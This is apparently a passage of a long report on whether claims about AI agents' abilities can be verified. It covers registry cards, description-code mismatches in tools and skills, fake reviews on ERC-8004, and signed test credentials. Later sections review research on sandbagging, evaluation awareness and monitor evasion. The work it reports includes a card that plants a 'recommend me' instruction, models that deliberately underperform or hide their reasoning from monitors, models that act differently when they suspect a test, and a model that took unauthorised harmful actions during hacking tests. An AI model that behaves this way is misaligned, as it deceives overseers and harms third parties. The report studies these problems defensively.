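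Two annotators independently labelled all 310 cards as benign, suspicious or malicious. They initially agreed on 300 cards (96.8%) and, after discussing the rest, settled on 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. Because most cards were plainly harmless, two people labelling at random in the same proportions would have agreed on about 84%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators agreed less often about which cards were suspicious. At least one of them gave 32 cards that label, but both gave it to only 22.

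The malicious card belonged to an agent that analyses cryptocurrencies. Its description included the claim that this agent should be the top recommendation whenever somebody recommends such tools. A person would probably read that as ordinary marketing, but a language model choosing between agents might follow it as an instruction.

The annotators judged only the text of the cards. They did not hire the agents or look at their code, so "benign" means that nothing in the card looked deceptive. A plainly worded card claiming that Larkbook gets 99% of entries right could have passed even if the true figure were 80%. So the 282 benign cards are not evidence that 91% of public agents do what their cards claim.

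### AI judges and false alarms

Operators of a registry with thousands of entries would want software to do this reading. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues gave the same instructions to nine language models and compared their verdicts with the human labels, counting the 28 suspicious and malicious cards together as untrustworthy. They also made 600 altered cards by inserting ten kinds of manipulation, one at a time, into each of 60 benign cards.

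| AI judge | Untrustworthy cards caught, of 28 | False alarms, of 282 benign cards | Altered cards caught, of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 23 | 2 (1%) | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25 | 14 (5%) | 97% |
| Mistral Nemo | 27 | 42 (15%) | 34% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 24 | 48 (17%) | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27 | 73 (26%) | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 28 | 80 (28%) | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 | 27 | 124 (44%) | 64% |
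| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 129 (46%) | 88% |
| Phi-4 | 28 | 131 (46%) | 57% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 untrustworthy cards, but it flagged 157 cards in total. A registry that rejected every flagged card would turn away almost half of its harmless applicants. With only 28 untrustworthy cards in the test, the difference between catching 25 and 27 could easily be luck, so the false-alarm column is more informative.

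One test isn't enough to choose a judge. Mistral Nemo, for example, caught 27 of the 28 real cards but only a third of the altered ones. Part of the drop is due to stricter scoring, since "suspicious" didn't count as a correct answer for half of the altered cards, only "malicious". But Mistral Nemo also missed 60% of the altered cards for which either answer counted. The researchers also had an AI model invent 260 cards from scratch, and the nine judges caught between 26% and 92% of them.

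Reading the text also catches the wrong things for a register's purposes. The researchers treat unsupported performance figures as a sign of manipulation, so Larkbook's "99% of entries correct" might attract suspicion even if Fenwick had measured it carefully, while its undeclared ability to run code would attract none. A judge that reads only the text is best at spotting boastful or manipulative writing, and a developer who leaves out a capability gives it nothing of that kind to spot.

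### Declared functions compared with code

Researchers have checked declarations more thoroughly for tool servers and skills, two kinds of component that agents use, because their code is often public. A tool server gives an agent functions it can call, such as searching files or placing an order. A skill is a package of instructions, and often scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. In both cases, the agent chooses based on the description, usually without seeing the code.

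Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared tools' descriptions with their code across 2,214 Python servers. Meng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SkillConsist*, had reviewers read the 500 most-downloaded skills on ClawHub, a public marketplace. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, audited skills from a curated benchmark and from GitHub, where they favoured popular projects.

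| Study | What the researchers compared | Share with a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 17,030 tools that had a description | 11% |
| Shi and colleagues | 2,214 tool servers, counting any faulty tool | 35% |
| Meng and colleagues | 500 popular ClawHub skills | 52% |
| Fan and colleagues | 488 GitHub skills | 67% |
| Fan and colleagues | 87 benchmark skills | 64% |

The rates rise with the size of the item examined because a single conflict is enough to count. A tool has one short description, while a skill may have pages of instructions and several scripts. Fan and colleagues also counted contradictions between two documents in the same package. For example, one skill for drawing charts named version 6 of a software library in one passage and version 7.9.0 in another. This is careless, but much less serious than a tool that secretly uploads files.

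Some of the faulty tools were much worse. Shi and colleagues found one that was described as providing weather forecasts, but its code looked up exchange rates. Another was described as asking for the user's approval before submitting an order to a financial exchange, but it submitted the order without asking. A third was described as converting PDF files "locally" but sent them to an outside service. A further 2,170 tools had no description.

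The 11% is probably somewhat low. Shi and colleagues used a language model to make the comparisons, and people then checked 400 of its results. Of the 200 tools they checked that the model had flagged, 192 were faulty, but so were five of the 200 it had passed. If these error rates hold for all 17,030 tools, about 2,200 of them are faulty, or 13%. This estimate is rough because it depends heavily on those five cases.

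The wording of the question made a large difference to the model's verdicts. When the researchers asked whether a description was consistent with the code, the model found only 47% of the mismatches in the checked sample. When they asked whether it was inconsistent, the model found all of them, but about a fifth of the mismatches it reported were not real. They got the best results by asking both questions and having the model reconcile any disagreement. A registry that asks an AI reviewer to "confirm" a developer's claims may therefore miss about half of the mismatches.

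Faulty tools were also concentrated, with 60% of them on just 183 servers that each had three or more. Developers probably reuse the same templates and habits across a server. One false description is therefore a good reason to check everything else the same developer has listed.

### Mostly overclaiming, as far as anyone has looked

The app labels were wrong mainly because developers left things out. With tools and skills, the most common fault is that the code doesn't do what the developer declared. Shi and colleagues put 35% of the faulty tools in this category, more than in any other, while 25% had undeclared side effects such as changing files or sending data elsewhere. Meng and colleagues recorded 442 mismatches in the ClawHub skills and 133 packages from a security test set. The code lacked a declared function in 218 cases, conflicted with the declaration in 183, and did something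 undeclared in only 41.

Incentives probably explain part of the difference, since an app looks better if it collects less data and a tool looks better if it does more. But researchers also look harder for some faults than for others. Fan and colleagues left out most cases in which the code could do more than the documents described, because they considered these typically harmless, so the low counts of undeclared functions are weak evidence that such functions are rare. They are typically harmless to someone who only wants a chart, but for a client deciding whether to give Larkbook access to its accounts, an undeclared function could be the most important thing to know.

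A mismatch does not always cause trouble when an agent uses the skill. Fan and colleagues built 49 tasks, each around one real mismatch, and had three language models attempt every task with the original skill, with a corrected one and with no skill. Correcting the skill raised the average score by 0.136 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.085 for Qwen3.6-35B, but only 0.023 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. All three models nearly always read the skill, but Claude Haiku 4.5 failed by following the mistake in 30% of runs, compared with 12% for DeepSeek, which often detected that something had gone wrong and worked around it.

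The researchers chose mismatches that a task could trigger, so a typical mismatch would matter less. But the same false statement can make one client's job fail and barely affect another client, so a registry's operators can't rank false claims by harm unless they know who will rely on them.

Mismatches are also an imperfect sign of malice. The security test set that Meng and colleagues used contains 84 malicious packages and 49 harmless ones. When they added their mismatch findings to an existing scanner, it caught 53 of the malicious packages, up from 42. But the reviewers had found a mismatch in only 60 of the 133 packages, so at least 24 malicious ones did what they declared and would have passed even a perfect check of their declarations.

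All these researchers could read the code. For a hosted agent like Larkbook, outsiders usually see only a web address, and nobody seems to have measured how often such agents' cards are accurate.

### What registries verify before listing a capability

Current registries and proposals are engineered quite differently, but most of their checks concern who published an entry. The MCP Registry, which lists tool servers, stores descriptions but no code. According to Singh and colleagues, it leaves validation logic to the publisher and code security to the sites that host the code.

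Three newer designs are still drafts or proposals. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes a scheme that ties an agent to a web domain and a cryptographic key, and leaves applications to decide what another agent may do. *Agent Directory Service* (Muscariello and Polic, 2026) specifies the AGNTCY directory, which spreads its records over many computers. The *ARD Specification* (Bu, Guha and Smith, 2026) proposes Agentic Resource Discovery, in which providers describe their agents on their own websites and search services index the descriptions.

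Two other designs allow evidence from third parties. *Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) proposes AgentFacts, a signed file that can carry certificates and test results. The second design, ERC-8004, is a standard Ethereum published for registries on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly.

| Design | What it checks | Evidence of ability |
|---|---|---|
| MCP Registry | The publisher's account and, for some names, its domain | The publisher's description |
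| Agent Name Service | Domain, current registration and possession of the key | Outside its scope |
| AGNTCY directory | Who published a record, and that nobody has altered it | The publisher's description, under standard skill headings |
| Agentic Resource Discovery | The link between an entry and its publisher | The publisher's description |
| AgentFacts | The signature of whoever issued a claim, and whether they have withdrawn it | Signed claims, with outside audits optional |
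| ERC-8004 | Which blockchain account controls the entry | The owner's description, with reviews and validators' scores optional |

Company directories, unlike public ones, can let an employer control what each listed agent may access, as Microsoft's Entra Agent ID does. The employer can then refuse access until its own staff have tested the agent, and can limit the damage if the agent's description turns out to be wrong.

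Agentic Resource Discovery also takes part of the choice of agent away from the language model. Bu, Guha and Smith want search services to rank agents by signals such as the publisher's identity, compliance information and patterns of use, which could make boastful descriptions less effective. But popularity is a poor substitute for testing, since half of ClawHub's most-downloaded skills did not match their declarations.

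An agent listed in the AGNTCY directory can change while its record stays the same. The directory identifies each record by a code calculated from the record's contents, so any edit produces a different code. Muscariello and Polic acknowledge that abilities are "often subjectively evaluated", and offer proof of a record's origin and integrity instead. But one of the two download addresses in their example record ends in "latest", a label that the publisher can move to new software at any time. A client who follows that address may get a different agent next month.

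### What happened when anyone could register

ERC-8004 is the only one of these designs with a large published study of what people registered. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 173,473 registrations on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. Only 3% of agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that declared at least one service. Together these are roughly 12,000 agents, or 7% of the total. The percentages are based on services that owners declared, though the abstract calls them "live", so the number of working agents may be even lower.

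Many entries were empty. On Ethereum, 53% never had a link to a description, and people had created almost half of the entries in bulk. About 98,700 agents had a usable description, but 77% of these used one of the 50 most common texts.

Growth in registrations is therefore weak evidence of growth in working agents, although the numbers are large. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026), which covered a larger set of blockchains, counted 386,665 identities and 527,270 reviews on 3 August 2026.

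The standard's designers expected reviews to help clients tell good agents from bad ones. The text published by Ethereum requires scores to be between 0 and 100 and the agent's owner to authorise each reviewer. The contracts that Xiong and colleagues studied enforce neither rule, and reviewers don't have to show that they have used the agent. A single extreme score could lower the average of the most-reviewed agent, which had 1,552 reviews, from 99.9 to zero. Manipulating a score typically costs a few cents or less.

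Xiong and colleagues flagged 74% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59% on BNB Smart Chain and 91% on Base as apparently coordinated fake accounts. Removing these accounts' reviews would leave 16% of rated agents on Ethereum, 78% on BNB Smart Chain and 87% on Base with no reviews. Detecting coordination from behaviour is uncertain, and some of the flagged accounts may belong to automated monitoring services. But the score is still of no use to clients who can't tell monitoring accounts from fake ones.

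The standard also provides for validators, who check an agent's work and record a score from 0 to 100. Xiong and colleagues found no working deployment of this validation system on the three chains, so the registry with the most entries was not yet using its main provision for independent testing. The agent's owner or operator requests the validation, names the validator and supplies the work to examine. As in the emissions scandal, this leaves room to manipulate the test, since an owner could send only its best work to a lenient validator. The standard leaves rewards and penalties for validators to other systems, and states that it "cannot cryptographically guarantee" that advertised capabilities are functional and harmless.

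### Test scores as signed credentials

A more promising proposal is to attach a test result signed by someone other than the developer. An independent laboratory might test Larkbook on 2,000 unseen invoices, find that 98.2% of the entries are correct, and sign a statement giving the score, the name and version of the test, the date and the agent's identity. Fenwick would then attach the statement to its registry entry. A client would check the signature, decide whether to trust the laboratory, and look up whether it has withdrawn the result.

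AgentFacts, by Raskar and colleagues, provides most of what a registry would need for third parties to vouch for capability claims. An entry can list performance on each capability, and a client can accept only issuers it trusts or require two independent audits. But issuers can include companies and industry groups as well as certification bodies, and the schema also allows an agent to certify itself. A claim that a developer such as Fenwick signed for its own agent would then have the same format as one signed by a laboratory. The CE mark has a similar problem. AgentFacts describes an architecture and reports no measurements of whether signed claims are more often true than unsigned ones.

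A credential also needs to identify what the laboratory tested. In an experiment by Fan and colleagues, correcting the same set of skills helped one model six times as much as another, so a score for a skill means little without the name of the model that used it. For Larkbook, the credential would have to name the underlying model, the tools and the instructions that Fenwick gives it. If Fenwick changes any of these, the signature stays valid but the score may be wrong.

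AgentFacts deals with age by giving each file an expiry time, after which clients should fetch it again. Fetching a file again does not repeat the test behind it, so the laboratory would also have to retest and reissue the score. How often depends on how fast agents change. Suppose Fenwick changes something that could affect Larkbook's accuracy once every 30 days on average, at random moments. If a credential lasts L days, the share of its life during which Larkbook is still the agent the laboratory tested is, on average,

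(30 / L) × (1 − e^(−L/30)).

| Credential lasts | Tests needed per year | Share of the time the score describes the current agent |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4 | 32% |
| 30 days | 12 | 63% |
| 7 days | 52 | 89% |
| 1 day | 365 | 98% |

American laboratories inspect factories that make electrical goods about four times a year. If an agent were tested that often but changed monthly, clients would be relying on an out-of-date score about two-thirds of the time. Not every change affects accuracy, but nobody knows which ones do without repeating the test.

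A better credential would end when the agent changes. The laboratory could calculate a code from Larkbook's model version, tools and instructions, as the AGNTCY directory does for its records, and include it in the signed statement. Any change would then produce a different code and void the score. This works well for a package that clients download, because they can calculate the code themselves. But Larkbook runs on Fenwick's computers, so a client would have to trust Fenwick to report the code correctly. ERC-8004 mentions special processors that can attest which program they are running, which would help with the parts that Fenwick controls. They would not reveal a change by the company that supplies the underlying model unless that company used them too.

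Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also argue in *AgentDID* that signed credentials are too static, and they propose checking an agent when a client hires it. The client sends the agent a fresh random number, which the agent must sign together with its credential, so that nobody can replay an old reply. The client then asks for evidence of the agent's current condition, such as its workload and whether it still has the right context. In their trials this took seconds and cost less than a dollar in blockchain fees. The check tests whether the agent is ready to work, but doesn't measure the quality of its work.

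A client could extend the idea by sending ten invoices with known answers before the real job. If a change of model had cut Larkbook's accuracy to 80%, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 89%. If accuracy had fallen only to 95%, the chance would be 40%, so this check detects large drops in accuracy better than small ones. It also assumes that Larkbook processes the ten invoices like any others, and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

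Some sellers propose to judge what is delivered instead of relying on declarations. Macaroon Network, a marketplace in APIs.io's catalogue, advertises that every listing states a test and that the buyer's payment goes through only if the result passes. Nobody has checked that claim either. The arrangement makes sense as a way to deter overclaiming, because a seller who exaggerates doesn't get paid, but it doesn't address under-reporting.

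## Models that hide abilities when tested

Even an honest developer can only declare the abilities that its tests reveal. To learn whether Larkbook could break into a badly protected server, Fenwick would have it attack practice servers and count how often it got in. The count would depend on how Fenwick worded the task, which tools it supplied and whether the underlying model performed as well as it could.

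### Four causes of a low score

Larkbook may simply lack the ability, in which case the low score is correct.

A model may also fail a task it can do because its developer has trained it to refuse dangerous requests or put filters in front of it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A tester who measured hacking ability through Fable would mostly be measuring the safeguards. With an earlier version, Fable 5, the tester might even have measured the wrong model. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* reports that Anthropic passed risky requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 and told the user it had done so.

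Weak elicitation is a failure by the tester. Poor instructions, missing tools or too few attempts can all leave an ability undiscovered.

The remaining cause is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test of ability than it could. A malicious developer could build this in, but it could also arise unintentionally, for example after a clumsy attempt to remove dangerous knowledge. A model might also infer on its own that a high score would have consequences it should avoid.

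The elicitation gap is one measure of how much an ordinary test missed. It is the score after the best elicitation minus the score under ordinary testing. These scores for Larkbook are invented, and each row adds something to the row above.

| How Fenwick tests Larkbook | Servers broken into, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 12, with 30 refusals |
| Safeguards switched off | 21 |
| Better instructions and tools | 34 |
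| Further training on a worked example | 46 |

The gap between 12% and 46% is 34 percentage points. Refusals account for nine of them, and better instructions and tools for another 13. The last 12 are ambiguous, because the training may have either taught Larkbook something useful or undone deliberate underperformance. The 54 servers that Larkbook never broke into are ambiguous too, and 46% is a minimum, because somebody may yet find a better way to elicit the ability.

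If Fenwick could not switch off the safeguards, it could be cautious and count every refusal as a success. That would give 42, more than the 34 Larkbook reached with better instructions and tools but less than the 46 it reached after further training.

Fenwick can see from the gap how wrong its declaration would have been, but not why. A gap can also appear when the model is hiding nothing, because a tester who tries many prompts and keeps the best result benefits from luck. Suppose a model's true score is 50% on a test of 100 questions, and Fenwick tries 16 prompts that make no difference. If the runs are independent, the best of the 16 scores will be about nine points too high on average.

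### A contest between hiders and testers

Researchers first demonstrated sandbagging in language models in 2024. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) recounts that leading models could underperform on selected tests when instructed to, and that some underperformed in invented scenarios without a direct instruction. According to *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), the model in these scenarios typically had reason to believe that a high score would lead to something bad, such as its developers shutting it down or removing its knowledge.

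Those experiments showed that models could sandbag, but not whether a tester would notice. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a contest. The researchers came from Anthropic, the research organisation FAR.AI, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. A red team of three or four people prepared models, some of which underperformed on purpose. A blue team of similar size had to identify those models and the tests on which they underperformed. The teams played a trial game with five simple models, then a final game with five harder ones.

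Each sandbagging model had a secret trigger that restored its full performance, so the referee knew which models were sandbagging. On at least one test, each of these models had to score at least ten percentage points higher with the trigger than without it. The honest models could not score more than five percentage points below the models they were made from, but the red team could give them odd behaviours to mislead the testers. The tests covered general reasoning, programming, hard science questions, hacking exercises and noughts and crosses.

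In the first phase of the final game, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read the models' answers, change their instructions and examine their internal workings. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models. The team estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | Verdict after phase one | Verdict after phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
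| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. It would have got three right by calling every model honest. After the first phase it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbaggers. Its correct verdict on Oak was partly luck, because it was most suspicious of Oak's reasoning score, which was genuine. The team probably exaggerated its probabilities somewhat, because to win it had to assign at least 90% to a sandbagger and at most 50% to an honest model.

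### What each detection method found

The blue team began by reading transcripts of the tests, with help from AI tools that looked for implausible mistakes. This method had caught one of the two sandbaggers in the trial game. This time, the team found nothing suspicious in Cedar, whose wrong answers looked like the ordinary mistakes of a weaker model. The method also raised many false alarms. One AI reviewer flagged Baobab as a sandbagger partly because its score of 49.9% was so close to half. Yew was functionally identical to an honest model that the blue team had for comparison, but the team expected a model of its apparent size to do better and so thought its mistakes were deliberate.

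Changing the instructions misled the team further. The team tried worked examples and sixteen other prompts, including Bible verses, expecting a sandbagger to improve more than an honest model. But several honest models improved at least as much as Cedar, and different models responded to different prompts, so the team couldn't use the comparison model to judge how much improvement was normal. Oak gained eight points on the hacking test, which the team correctly treated as suspicious, but the team had no principled way to tell such a gain from an innocent one. Questioning the models and trying to trick them into confessing didn't work either.

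The most useful method in the first phase was the deception probe, a simple statistical detector that reads a model's internal activity and is calibrated on honest and dishonest statements. Probes gave high readings for Cedar on many tests, but they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, which the red team had planned. Maple's readings looked high because the blue team had compared them with too few ordinary conversations, and the probes for Oak never worked properly. The blue team could not tell which readings to trust, so it gave them little weight.

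Training worked much better. In the second phase, the blue team trained the model repeatedly on one correct solution to a task, then measured its score on the whole test. Cedar improved sharply wherever it had been sandbagging. The team ran out of time to try this with Oak on the hacking test. When the researchers did so after the game, Oak gained about 35 points, whereas its secret trigger restored only 13. Training on one solution revealed the hidden ability but greatly overstated how much Oak had been hiding.

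Honest models also improved. Baobab gained ten points on the science questions, and the comparison model gained ten on some reasoning tasks. In noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly 100% because the opponent always played the same way and a model could copy the winning moves.

It mattered a great deal that the training example came from the same test. Training Cedar on a science question raised its hacking score by 17 points, but training Oak on reasoning or programming didn't raise Oak's. A tester who didn't think to check for hacking would have missed Oak's hidden hacking ability entirely. Training the models to stop refusing raised no scores and lowered most of them.

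After the game, when the researchers knew which models were sandbagging, they tried more methods. Probes calibrated specifically on sandbagging worked about as well as the general ones. The researchers also added random noise to models to try to disrupt whatever was holding them back. This raised scores by an average of 9% on the tests where models sandbagged and 4% on those where they performed well, a difference too small and erratic to rely on. Finally, the researchers broke the models' internal activity into separate features that people can interpret. They found features related to errors and refusal in the sandbagging models, but they also found a prominent refusal feature in an unmodified model.

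A method that takes less work comes from psychologists who test whether patients are faking memory loss. On a test with four options per question, somebody who knows nothing should get about 25%. A person who gets 10 of 100 right has almost certainly recognised the correct answers and avoided them, since the chance of scoring that low by guessing is about one in 7,000. But *Below-Chance Blindness* found that small language models told to underperform favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answer. In a follow-up study, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), one model chose option E or F in 58% of its answers. Such a pattern could itself be a warning sign, though probably only when a model underperforms clumsily.

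### Removing the problem instead of detecting it

Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train a model on correct examples of the task before measuring its dangerous abilities. The developer then doesn't need to decide whether the model was sandbagging. The training also corrects for weak elicitation, and false alarms no longer matter, because an honest model that improves gets a more accurate score. For the longer term, Taylor and colleagues want research into whether such training keeps working and into better ways to detect sandbagging, since people will still want to know whether a model is deceiving them.

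The results are encouraging, but they come from a small experiment with one blue team, and both sandbaggers in the final game came from the same original model. The red team built the sandbagging in directly, so the game represents a dishonest developer better than an honest one whose model learned to sandbag on its own. If a model reasons its way into sandbagging, the behavior might be easier to catch, because the reasoning could appear in writing. It might also be harder to remove, because the model could perform well whenever it suspected it was in training and keep underperforming elsewhere.

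Training also needs correct examples, which are easy to obtain for a hacking exercise with a known solution but not for open-ended work such as research. In addition, training requires access to the model itself. Fenwick rents Larkbook's model over the internet and may not be able to train it. A register's operators could not do so unless the model's maker cooperated.

### Whether models on sale do this unprompted

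In most of the newer experiments, researchers still tell the model to underperform, directly or through strong hints. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises one in which researchers asked models to aim for a particular score on a general knowledge test. Models that were better at following instructions were more susceptible to these requests. This shows that capable models can control their scores, but not that they would underperform without being asked.

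*In-Context Environments* gave models cues about the consequences of a test, and found that poor performance was harder to fake in programming. Models wrote in their reasoning that they would underperform, but then produced correct code. If that holds more widely, an ability like Larkbook's code-running may be harder for a model to hide than knowledge tested by multiple-choice questions.

*Propensities Please* (Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest recent search for this kind of behaviour. It tested 13 openly available models and found none that reliably behaved well only because they thought someone was watching. The tests were simple scenarios that threatened the model or its developer, for example with the model's withdrawal from service, and offered a way out through misconduct. The models mostly declined out of honesty, or misbehaved while acknowledging that they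 were in a test. Because these scenarios tested conduct, they are only indirect evidence about hidden abilities.

Haroen and colleagues then instructed one of the models, Kimi K2.6, to pursue a goal and conceal it. They gave it data-analysis questions, some with a note saying that a high score would count as a sign of dangerous ability. It underperformed on 43% of the questions with the note and on none of the others. The 43% rate depended largely on how believable Kimi found the note. In its written reasoning, Kimi doubted the note in about half the cases, and then it nearly always answered properly. When it accepted the note, it underperformed about 95% of the time. After further training convinced it that the note was true, the overall rate rose to 96%.

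Developers publish their own findings in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its monitoring had found no instances of sandbagging by Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains why such a result is hard to interpret. When OpenAI's testers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade the monitors that read its written reasoning, it could underperform on tests without the monitors noticing. Its reasoning was also less likely to contain incriminating information than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

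OpenAI points out that it had mostly instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that in its other tests Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. But six days after publishing the card, it added that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### Models that recognise a test

To sandbag only when tested, a model must be able to tell a test from ordinary use, an ability called evaluation awareness. There is much stronger evidence for this ability than for unprompted sandbagging. Language models seem to pick it up as they become more capable, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect an emissions test.

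In July 2026 AISI tested the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and safeguards off. The model took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). After this accident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) made the clearest recent comparison in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, putting eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how common such actions were.

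Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise in 60% of runs. Two newer Claude models did so far less often, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. The newer models also wrote far more often that they might be in a test of their conduct, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. AISI could not tell how much of the change came from better conduct and how much from better recognition of the test.

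Counting only the cases where models write that they are being tested probably underestimates how often they recognise a test. When AISI asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified a test of conduct. The question itself can plant that idea, so the true figure for the original runs could be anywhere between the rate at which the model wrote this unprompted and 45%. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translated a model's internal activity into text and found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 treated a situation as a test without writing that it was one.

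Anthropic now uses internal readings of this kind in its audits. For the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested influenced a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and criticises the company for not estimating how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

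It is hard to predict whether a model will behave better or worse when it recognises a test. In 2025 OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research found that a model took fewer covert actions when it reasoned about being tested. But Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* quotes researchers at Google DeepMind who found that Google's Gemini did not reliably behave better when it recognised an artificial scenario, and behaved worse when it took the scenario for a puzzle. GPT-6 Astra's behaviour fits the Gemini finding. In 89% of runs in AISI's exercises, it wrote that its tools were returning made-up results, yet it attempted the attack in 32%.

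The size of the effect also varies. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish tests from real use internally, but that this had only modest effects on its behaviour. In 2025 the company held back some results for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often recognised the test scenarios and Anthropic did not trust its behaviour in them to be representative (quoted in Willison, 2025).

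An informal experiment suggests a simple way to measure how much models change their behavior when told they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports results from a task that tempts models to cheat, run with and without an opening line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it tentative.

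A register could run the same comparison on tests of ability, but only a difference in scores would be informative. A model would score the same in both versions if it suspected a test in each or paid no attention to whether it was being tested.

Nearly all this evidence concerns conduct, such as whether a model cheats or attacks someone. Nobody has shown that a commercially available model lowers its scores on ability tests because it recognises that it is being tested. Recognising a test gives a model the opportunity to hide its abilities, but it would also need a reason to do so.

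### How much weight to give a failed search

There is a fairly good case that sandbagging is mainly a laboratory phenomenon. In the strongest demonstrations, researchers told the model to underperform, built the behaviour in, or invented a scenario that encouraged it. Developers also train models to score well, which usually encourages them to inflate their results rather than underperform. The models in peralice's experiment cheated to raise their scores, and Fable 5.2 sometimes misreported its solutions to make them look acceptable.

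Searches for sandbagging are not yet good enough for finding nothing to mean much. Suppose 5% of models hide a dangerous ability, and an inspection catches half of those and wrongly flags 10% of the honest ones. A model that passes still has a 2.8% chance of hiding something, down from 5%. If the inspection caught 95% of hidden abilities, that chance would fall to 0.3%. About four in five of the models flagged by the weaker inspection would be honest. The blue team in the auditing game did worse than this hypothetical inspection in its first phase, when the only model it cleared was a sandbagger.

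Refusals and weak testing are probably much more common reasons for under-reporting in 2026 than sandbagging. Both are well documented, and neither requires the model to have a motive for hiding its abilities. But sandbagging is the cause that a developer taking ordinary care is least likely to discover. Recent models are also better than earlier ones at recognising tests and controlling their own scores, both of which sandbagging requires.

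### What a registrar could conclude from a low score

A low score is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability when its developer wanted a high score. If Fenwick reports that Larkbook gets only 80% of entries right, the company has probably tried everything it could to raise the figure, because clients pay for accuracy. A low score for hacking is weaker evidence, because Fenwick had no commercial reason to keep trying after the first failures.

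A registrar should therefore treat a low score for a dangerous ability as the minimum the model can do, and ask how hard the tester tried to get a higher score.

| What the tester did | What a low score supports |
|---|---|
| Ran an ordinary test and counted refusals as failures | The agent rarely does this when someone simply asks |
| Removed safeguards and tried many prompts and tools | Most users would struggle to get the agent to do this |
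| Also trained the model on correct examples of the same task | The ability is probably weak or absent, for tasks like these |

Questioning the agent can't replace any of this. When AISI asked Mythos 5 directly about an attack it was carrying out, the model often answered correctly that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. In simulated runs based on the same information, it carried on with the attack. So even a model's accurate answers about its own conduct can be a poor guide to what it does, and its answers about its abilities may be no better.

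Larkbook's entry could then read "broke into 12 of 100 practice servers, safeguards on, no further training", which is true and much harder to misread than "cannot attack servers". Fenwick probably can't do the training needed to justify a stronger statement, so the register would need that result from the company that makes the underlying model. Until the register has it, it is safer to assume that Larkbook can do whatever anyone has got the same model to do with similar tools, even if Fenwick has never seen Larkbook do it.

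## How AI developers report the dangerous abilities of their own models

Fenwick and the register both depend on what the maker of Larkbook's underlying model reports about the model's dangerous abilities. The largest makers publish test results in system cards. They also publish safety frameworks that set danger thresholds and promise safeguards for any model that reaches one. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI wrote the framework, runs most of the tests and decides whether a model has reached a threshold. Its report could therefore understate the danger even if every number were correct.

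Much of the best evidence on how developers report dangerous abilities comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), because OpenAI admits many of the weaknesses itself. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding agent released in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity.

### Where a report can understate danger

Developers can't measure an ability without a suitable test. OpenAI believed that a model with strong hacking skills would be riskier inside the company if it also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It had no robust test for this ability and relied on indirect ones, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told critics that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in these tests and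 that its internal experts agreed.

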